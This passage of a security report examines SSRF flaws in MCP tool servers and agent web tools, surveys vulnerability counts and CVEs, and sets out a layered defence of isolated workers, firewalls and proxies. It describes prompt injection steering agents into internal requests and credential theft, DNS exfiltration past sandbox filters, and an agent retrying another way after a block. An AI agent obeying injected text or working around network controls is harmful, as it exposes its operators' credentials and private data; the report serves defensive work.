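The comparison comes from people with a rival tool, and some of the "sound" servers may have had other faults that a scanner correctly flagged. BlueRock's method may be far more accurate than either of these. But nobody can interpret the 36.7% figure without knowing how often the scanner is wrong.

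Even an exploitable flaw may do no harm in a particular deployment. The damage depends on what the machine running the server can reach and who can influence the agent, and a scan of the repository doesn't show either.

| Survey | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock | Over 7,000 servers | Potential exposure to SSRF | 36.7% |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers in directories | SSRF issues from a scan | 422, so at most 4.4% of servers |
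| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaws of all kinds, scaled up from a hand-checked sample | About 610 after correction, at most 115 of them SSRF |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | New flaws with a working attack | 106, with SSRF in nine of the 66 listed |

In October, Divya (2026) reported another survey in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, whose researchers verified 253 flaws across 118 servers. These totals alone are not enough to calculate a rate.

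None of these surveys counts harmful deployments. TrendAI's 1,467 exposed servers are at least real installations, but that count measures who can connect to a server, not whether its code is sound. It also omits servers that run on a user's own computer and never listen on the network.

### Flaws in widely used servers

The surveys count every repository equally, but one flaw in a popular server can matter more than dozens in abandoned ones. The server mcp-atlassian, which has had more than 4 million downloads, connects agents to Atlassian's workplace programs, including Confluence, which companies use for internal documents. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes two flaws in versions before 0.17.0.

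The SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-27826, scores 8.2. The server read the Atlassian site's address from headers in the incoming request, so an attacker could substitute another address. Bishop Fox explains that by default the server accepted connections from the whole local network and had no login, so anyone on that network could send such a request without involving a model. The other flaw, CVE-2026-27825, let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. The researchers used the two flaws together to take credentials from a developer's machine and then run their own code on it. Neither flaw's score reflects this combined attack. Version 0.17.0 limits the server to an allowlist of domains.

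Grafana, which makes dashboards for monitoring computer systems, had an SSRF flaw with a score of 9.1, CVE-2026-19516.

Some vulnerable servers already check the URLs they fetch. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), dated 2 December, describes a flaw with a score of 9.2 in the fetch tool mcp-fetch-server. The flaw is in the functions that validate a URL and the IP address it resolves to, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. A survey that looked only for missing checks would have missed this flaw.

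### Is the cause structural?

Five organisations have fixed SSRF flaws in their tool servers after the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin contacted them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one that deals with Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in October.

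Mohiuddin argued in May that the cause was structural, and predicted that if he was right, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. He regards the five fixes as confirmation.

The prediction came true, but other explanations would also account for the result. SSRF has been on OWASP's list of the ten main web risks since 2021, and unrelated teams were making this mistake in ordinary web applications long before MCP existed. Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw, and we can't tell from the five fixes how many servers he found without it.

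The details also count against a strong version of the claim. Google's toolbox let redirects lead away from a configured backend (CVE-2026-14540), while Weaviate's settings accepted addresses outside Google's API. JPMorgan adapted its documentation search server from an AWS project that never fetched URLs supplied by callers. JPMorgan's version had two tools that fetched content, one of which checked an allowlist while the other fetched any URL. Nothing in the protocol forced this mistake, since one of the two tools avoided it.

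The weaker claim, that the protocol makes the mistake easy and does nothing to catch it, is more convincing. Sun and colleagues point out that MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool but enforces no limits on what the tool may then do. The specification requires web-based servers to check the Origin header, so Syed overstates the problem in saying that it has no binding security requirements, but no equivalent rule seems to cover the addresses a tool fetches. Meiri, who manages AI security research at Akamai, argues that the July 2026 revision leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries. TrendAI also calls the weakness systemic, because different providers' servers had a similar mix of problems, and blames an industry-wide lack of input validation.

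The DNS rebinding flaw in the MCP SDKs had a structural cause. Many servers inherited an unsafe default from the same code, and the maintainers could fix it for new servers by changing that default. Fetch tools mostly rely on general HTTP libraries, so there is no single default to change. One way to test Mohiuddin's claim would be to build a guarded fetch function into the SDKs and see whether SSRF reports fell.

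### The dispute over MarkItDown

Some tools are meant to open any address they receive, and people disagree about whether these are vulnerable. The tool server for Microsoft's MarkItDown takes the address of a web page or file and returns the contents as Markdown. BlueRock reported the lack of any restriction on addresses as an SSRF vulnerability, because an attacker could use the tool to get the credentials of an AWS machine that uses version 1 of the metadata service. Microsoft disagreed, telling Dark Reading in a statement quoted by Petri that the scenario requires a user to deliberately use the feature in a way "outside its intended design".

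OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes a different attack, in which a malicious program on the same computer asks a running MarkItDown server for private files. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, this was one of three findings, and the other two received CVE numbers. Microsoft rejected this one as working as intended, so a survey that counts CVEs will leave it out.

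Microsoft has a reasonable case. People want to convert files from their own disks and documents from their company's intranet, and a converter that refused internal addresses would often be useless to them. When a user asks for such a document, the server has no access that the user lacks, so the request doesn't meet MITRE's conditions for a confused deputy. MarkItDown's documentation, which Socket reproduces, states that the server has no authentication and runs with its user's privileges, and recommends that it listen only on the local machine. The MCP project takes a similar approach with its reference fetch server, whose README warns that the tool can access internal addresses. OX's attack also needs a hostile program already on the computer, and a program running under the user's account can usually read the user's files anyway.

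The researchers' best reply is that Microsoft's statement assumes a person chooses the address. In an agent, the model chooses it, perhaps after reading a web page written by a stranger who doesn't have the user's access. An attack therefore doesn't require the user to misuse anything. Having the server listen only on the local machine doesn't prevent this, because the injected request comes from the agent, which is the server's legitimate client. A developer who reads that the server runs with the user's privileges may not realise that, on a cloud machine, these can include the privileges of the machine's role.

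Microsoft is right about a laptop whose owner picks every document, but the researchers' view is correct for a hosted agent that reads outside text. The same package serves both, so the practical question is what the default should be. OpenClaw blocks private networks unless the operator opts in. MarkItDown could do the same, and people who need their intranet would only have to add a line of configuration. The researchers have the stronger argument about the default, though it is debatable whether the current behaviour should be called a "vulnerability".

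Researchers have to take a side in this dispute when they count flaws. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to perform privileged operations, such as running any command, yet their list of SSRF flaws includes url-download-mcp, whose name suggests that it is meant to fetch URLs. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed some findings in servers that use stdio, reasoning that anyone who can talk to such a server directly already has access, though they concede that a malicious model could still exploit some of these findings. BlueRock counted the behaviour itself, which probably explains much of why its figure is higher.

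### Attacks in the wild

All the flaws above came from researchers. Criminals do exploit SSRF in AI software, but the confirmed cases lie elsewhere.

In one week of 2025, attackers made about 10,500 attempts to exploit CVE-2024-27564, an SSRF flaw in a third-party client for ChatGPT. An ordinary visitor to the client's website could supply the address to fetch without going through a model. This figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

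The August 2026 attacks on MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning models, succeeded. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), MLflow can send a notification to an address the user supplies. It checked that address, but it followed redirects without checking them and looked up the host name again instead of reusing the IP address it had checked. Anyone who could contact the server could trigger a test notification without logging in and read the reply. SecurityWeek reports that attackers were using this to steal cloud credentials through the metadata service. According to the security company WatchTowr, the attacks began within hours of the flaw getting its CVE number. CISA gave American federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, version 3.15.0.

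MLflow had the same two gaps that recur in agents' web tools, but its faulty code delivers notifications without involving an agent. The toolkit that attackers exploited in April 2026 was not an agent's web tool either. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a confirmed SSRF attack on an agent's web tool.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a request for an internal page looks much like any other fetch in the logs, and few users would connect a stolen credential with an article their agent read weeks earlier. Attackers are also interested in AI systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI services, including gateways running LiteLLM, in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

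Attackers may have had easier targets. They can scan the internet for MLflow and send every copy the same request, whereas a prompt injection works only if an agent reads it and the model follows it. If a tool server accepts connections from the internet without requiring a login, however, attackers can call its tools directly. Operators of such a server should assume they may have only hours to install the fix once its SSRF flaw becomes public.

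## Isolating the web tool from the internal network

Attackers began exploiting the MLflow flaw within hours after it received a CVE number, and few operators install fixes that quickly. An operator can prepare for the next flaw by running the web tool on a machine that has no route to internal services. If the address guard then fails to block a forged request, the request can reach only the public internet, which the attacker could already reach.

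A container or virtual machine doesn't by itself isolate the web tool from the internal network. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that this kind of sandbox keeps a program away from the host machine and other customers' programs but still lets it probe internal services over the network. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which sells sandboxes, but the point applies to any vendor's product.

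A full arrangement has six parts. The separate worker and the firewall rules provide most of the protection against SSRF.

### A separate worker for web requests

The agent's host program usually needs the company's data, so it stays on the company's network. The web tool runs in a worker, a small program on its own machine in a separate part of the network. The host program sends the worker a URL and gets the page's text back. Network rules let the host program connect to the worker but block the worker from connecting to the host program, and the worker has no route to databases, administration pages or other teams' services.

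Isolation protects against guard failures, including ones nobody has found yet, but it covers only the requests that go through the worker. Pydantic AI downloaded attachments and OpenClaw's chat extensions fetched media in code that few people would have thought of as a web tool. An operator can find such code by limiting the host program's outgoing connections to the worker, the model provider and any other services it needs. Any forgotten download will then fail and show up in testing.

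The worker also needs its own public IP address, so that a forged request can't get into outside services that allow access from the company's known addresses.

This setup adds one more service to run and a small delay on each request. A company can rent the service, as TheLibrarian.io did after Mindgard's report, but the provider then sees every URL the agent requests.

### Firewall rules outside the tool

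A firewall filters each connection by IP address, regardless of which program opens it or how that program got the address. The worker's firewall can simply allow connections to the outbound proxy and refuse all others. The proxy's machine needs more rules because the proxy also connects to addresses that outsiders can influence. Its firewall should refuse connections to private and link-local ranges, other blocks that IANA marks as not globally reachable, and any public addresses that the company uses internally. The rules must cover both IPv4 and IPv6.

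Some traffic bypasses these rules. Loopback requests don't leave the machine, so a network firewall can't block them, and no other service on the worker's machine should listen on loopback. AWS's standard firewall rules, called security groups, don't apply to the metadata service or Amazon's own DNS server, so blocking the metadata service takes a rule on the machine itself. Testing the firewall with a single private address could easily miss both gaps.

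Firewalls are also poorly suited to allowing websites by name. OpenAI publishes a sample container for its coding agent, Codex, with a firewall that allows only listed destinations. *Agent approvals & security* calls it a starting point, because an operator who relies on domain names has to refresh the addresses as they change and guard against DNS rebinding. Large hosting companies also serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. It's easier to have the firewall filter address ranges and the proxy filter names.

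### An outbound proxy that looks up names

The worker gives the proxy a host name. The proxy compares it with the allowlist, if there is one, looks up the name, checks every address returned and connects to one that passed. Because the same program does the lookup, the check and the connection, an attacker can't use DNS rebinding to change the address between the check and the connection. A redirect to another host reaches the proxy as a new request and goes through the same checks.

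The worker then doesn't need DNS access, and the tool's own guard becomes shorter. The guard still checks the scheme, port and host, and refuses internal addresses written as numbers. OpenClaw offers this arrangement as an option for its fetch tool.

A proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it, and programs can ignore proxy settings. Vercel avoids this problem by running its firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine, and redirecting all TCP connections and DNS queries through it. Docker also sends every outgoing TCP connection from its sandboxes through a proxy on the user's machine, and blocks other protocols by default. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents in Anthropic's cloud, uses proxy settings, but Pluto Security found that a program that ignored them could not query DNS directly and that a firewall blocked its direct connections.

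A request can also get past a filter that checks only host names. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the company's filter reads the host name at the start of an encrypted connection and normally doesn't decrypt the request that follows, which can name a different site on the same servers. Many hosting providers reject such mismatches, but Vercel's filter doesn't by default. Vercel suggests allowing narrow host names whose servers host nothing else, or using rules that make the firewall decrypt the traffic. Decryption requires the worker to trust a certificate from the proxy, and programs with their own lists of trusted certificates need extra configuration.

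Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a way for an agent to send data past Vercel's filter through a permitted server, and that Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a patch. Both this weakness and the mismatched names mainly threaten private data, because the sandbox still connects only to servers the filter permits.

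An operator can also misread what a policy does. Tuttle mentions allowlists that permit everything when they are empty. In Vercel's policies, an empty allowlist permits nothing, so a policy that only lists private ranges to block refuses all traffic. To let an agent read the whole web but not the company's network, an operator has to permit every domain and also deny the private ranges, since denials take precedence.

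### No cloud role and no stored secrets

The worker should have no cloud role, for the reasons given in the section on metadata services, and no keys in files or environment variables, which any program in a sandbox can normally read. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex makes customers' configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no dedicated secrets store in its cloud sessions, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* tells users not to put credentials in environment variables.

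When a tool has to log in to an outside service, the proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the worker, as Vercel's firewall does for destinations that the customer configures. Similarly, a Claude Code session holds only a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token.

An attacker who takes over the worker can't copy a credential that isn't stored there, but can still send requests that the proxy will authenticate. The proxy should therefore limit what those requests may do. Claude Code's GitHub proxy accepts new code only on the session's current branch and limits API requests to the repositories attached to the session. Adding credentials at the proxy works only for protocols that the proxy can interpret. Vercel, for example, can't add them to PostgreSQL connections.

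### The AgentCore package flaws

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs code in an isolated virtual machine. Customers can attach an execution role, which determines the AWS resources that the code can use.

In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in AgentCore's Python SDK, the code that developers use to connect to the service. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), the cause was a helper function that installed software packages. The function put the package's name into a system command, so a crafted name could add other commands. BeyondTrust's researchers used this to run commands inside the sandbox and read the execution role's temporary credentials, but they did not break the virtual machine's isolation.

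AWS had already repaired the function twice. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a June bulletin, attributes the first flaw to an incomplete blocklist. Version 1.6.1 replaced the blocklist with stricter validation, but BeyondTrust found that a crafted package name could bypass that too. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced in July that version 1.18.1 fixed the second flaw. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 on the older CVSS scale and 8.4 on the newer one. It advises customers to upgrade and not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function.

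These flaws can expose credentials, which is what makes SSRF dangerous on cloud machines, and a blocklist failed here too. They are not SSRF, since the attacker supplies a package name rather than an address. An attacker could get credentials only if outside input reached the function, the SDK was a vulnerable version, and the customer had attached a role. BeyondTrust recommends not attaching a role where the code doesn't need AWS.

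That advice will stay useful now that the flaws are fixed, because the Code Interpreter is designed to run code that a model writes. An attacker who steers the model through prompt injection may not need a flaw in the SDK.

### A new container or virtual machine for each task

Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, while each virtual machine has its own. This makes it easier for a program to break out of a container than out of a virtual machine and attack the machine underneath. Tools such as gVisor, which Anthropic uses for Managed Agents, put an extra layer between a container and the kernel. Anthropic gives each Managed Agents session a new container and each Claude Code cloud session a new virtual machine.

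Discarding the sandbox after each task has the same benefits as starting a fresh browser. A container also normally has its own loopback address, so the tool inside can't contact services listening on the host's loopback. Letting the container share the host's network, a common shortcut when connections fail, removes that protection.

The sandbox can also add an internal address that the developer doesn't know about. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026) found that the virtual machines running agents on AgentCore had a metadata service that didn't require session tokens, the safeguard AWS had added in version 2 of its ordinary metadata service. Hadad warned that attackers could have exploited this through standard web vulnerabilities. AWS has since made fixes.

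Starting a new sandbox for every page would waste time and memory, so it makes more sense to keep one for the whole task. The agent loses its cache and logins when the task ends, which is inconvenient on sites that require a login.

### Logs of refused requests

A web tool that reads public pages has almost no reason to request a private address, so even one refused request is worth investigating. For each refusal, the proxy should record the task, the requested host, the address it resolved to and the rule that blocked the request. Successful attacks can be hard to spot. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker's activity could look like the application's normal work in AWS's logs.

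Some products already show refusals to users. According to GitHub (2025), when the firewall around its Copilot coding agent blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the page where programmers review a proposed change. Claude Code's proxy records the host names that sessions request. Codex can export detailed logs, but OpenAI leaves this off by default.

The agent also needs an explanation when a request is blocked, so that it can tell the user why a page is missing. Managed Agents returns an error that names the blocked host. The error doesn't help someone scan for services, because the proxy refuses the request before connecting and gives the same answer whether or not anything is listening. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that an agent can retry in a different way after a site blocks a request, so the task should probably stop after several refusals.

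Logs are easy to collect, but somebody has to read them. They also accumulate private information, since URLs often contain search terms and names, so operators should delete old entries.

### Network defaults in agent products

Many agents can run code or system commands. A program an agent writes can request any address, so a code sandbox with network access is also a web tool. Vendors choose very different defaults for these sandboxes. Most of the entries below come from the vendors' own documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, AWS's *Resource management* and E2B's *Internet access*, which covers a sandbox service for developers. The entry for Managed Agents comes from a June 2026 test by Pluto Security.

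| Product | Network access by default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None; Codex asks before running a command that needs the network | OpenAI |
| Codex in the cloud | Full internet during setup, none while the agent works | OpenAI |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Listed sites only, such as package registries and GitHub | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents | Unrestricted outbound internet | Pluto Security |
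| Copilot coding agent | GitHub's recommended allowlist, as of July 2025 | GitHub |
| AgentCore's built-in Code Interpreter | The most restrictive settings AWS offers | AWS |
| Vercel Sandbox | The whole internet, and any private network the customer has connected | Vercel |
| E2B | The whole internet | E2B |

Finished coding agents block all or nearly all network access by default, while most of the services that developers build on allow it. The open default is understandable, because developers usually begin by installing packages, but it means the word "sandbox" is a poor guide to what a program can contact. Vercel's default matters most for SSRF, because a company that connects its private network for one trusted program also opens that network to every sandbox that has the connection and no stricter policy.

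If a user turns on network access for Codex's commands on a laptop, the commands can connect directly to anything the laptop can reach, including the office network. A separate feature, off by default, sends the traffic through a filtering proxy. With that feature on, Codex refuses host names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. An exception for a local service must give its exact address or the name "localhost". OpenAI says checking host names this way reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, and advises users who expect hostile DNS to add egress control at a lower layer.

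Codex's web search works separately from its network access. By default it reads from an index of pages that OpenAI has already collected, so a search can't send a live request to an internal address. The indexed pages may still contain injected instructions. The cloud version also lets customers restrict requests to types that normally only read data. This limit is useful unless an internal service lets those requests change data, as TicketOracle's did.

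For Managed Agents, Anthropic recommends "limited" networking, which permits only the hosts that the customer lists. It warns that in unrestricted mode, "Model behavior is not a security control". The customer's list applies to both the sandbox and the search and fetch tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, so adding a site for the agent to read also lets code in the sandbox contact it. Pluto Security found that the network controls held up under testing, but that Anthropic silently added six of its own infrastructure hosts to the list.

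AgentCore's Code Interpreter has three network modes. Sandbox mode allows limited access to AWS services, including S3 storage, and Public mode allows internet access. VPC mode connects the tool to the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS. Hadad showed that code in Sandbox mode could still exchange data with outside servers through DNS lookups. A later test published on haitmg.pl, a personal blog, found that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode considerably, but that data could still get out in VPC mode unless the customer added a DNS firewall.

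AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks a custom Code Interpreter as non-compliant in Public or Sandbox mode, so only VPC mode passes. VPC mode helps prevent data leaks because the customer's own network rules apply. However, it can increase the risk from SSRF because, unlike the other two modes, it gives the tool a route to internal databases. A customer can pass the check without creating that route by connecting the tool to a separate private network with nothing else in it.

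### Agents that must read company systems

Isolation is harder for an agent that answers questions from the company's wiki or updates its support tickets, since it needs some route into the network. Giving a general web tool that route would undo the isolation. It's better to give the agent a separate tool for each internal service. The developer hard-codes the service's address in the tool, the model supplies only a page number or search terms, and the firewall lets each tool contact only its own service.

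Each tool should act with the permissions of the user who made the request. Many developers instead give the tool a shared account that can read everything. This makes the tool a confused deputy again, since anyone who influences the agent can use that account's access. If the tool passes on a token issued for the current user, the service can apply the same rules as if that user had opened the page directly. This is close to Hardy's remedy, in which the permission is sent with the request.

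Each internal service must check the caller's identity token on every request, including requests from inside the network. Being on the network is then not enough to get access, and a forged request from a forgotten tool gets a login page. This is the only measure here that fixes the weakness in the internal service. It also takes the most work, because old services often have no individual logins and need a server in front of them that checks identity. It won't help much if employees can already read far more than they need.

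Vendors offer several ways to connect agents to company systems:

- AWS added private network connections for AgentCore's browser and code tools in September 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025). A browser can open any address it can reach, so customers need firewall rules that narrow the connection to particular services.
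- Anthropic offers "MCP tunnels" to tool servers inside a company's network. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the organisation's administrators manage them. Exposing chosen tools is closer to the design above than exposing a network, but a tool server with an SSRF flaw would bring the problem back.
- AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These should make it easier to limit and trace each agent. An agent that serves a whole department would still need the user's permissions as well, or its identity would combine everyone's access.

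### Four requests through the layers

Suppose a company's support agent has an isolated web tool, as described above, and a separate wiki tool. The table follows four requests.

| Request | What happens | Layer that decides | If that layer failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public page of a supplier's manual | The proxy looks up the name, finds a public address and fetches the page | Outbound proxy | The page might not load, but no internal service is at risk |
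| A public page that redirects to an internal address written as a number | The tool runs its guard on the redirect, and the guard refuses it | The tool's guard | The proxy would refuse the address |
| A name that had a public address a minute ago and now has an internal one | The guard sees an ordinary name, and the proxy's lookup returns the internal address | Outbound proxy | The firewall on the proxy's machine would block the connection |
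| A wiki page that the user may read | The wiki tool sends the page number and the user's token, and the wiki returns the page | The wiki's own login check | The user might see the wrong wiki pages, but the tool can't contact other services |

If the model gives the wiki's address to the web tool by mistake, the proxy refuses the request. The web tool's description should include an instruction to use the wiki tool for company pages. Otherwise the logs will fill with harmless refusals, making the serious ones harder to find.

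An injected instruction could still make the agent read a wiki page and then leak part of it in a request to a public address, because the layers permit each step. To prevent this, the company can limit the web tool to a short allowlist, or turn the tool off for the rest of a task once the agent has read anything private.
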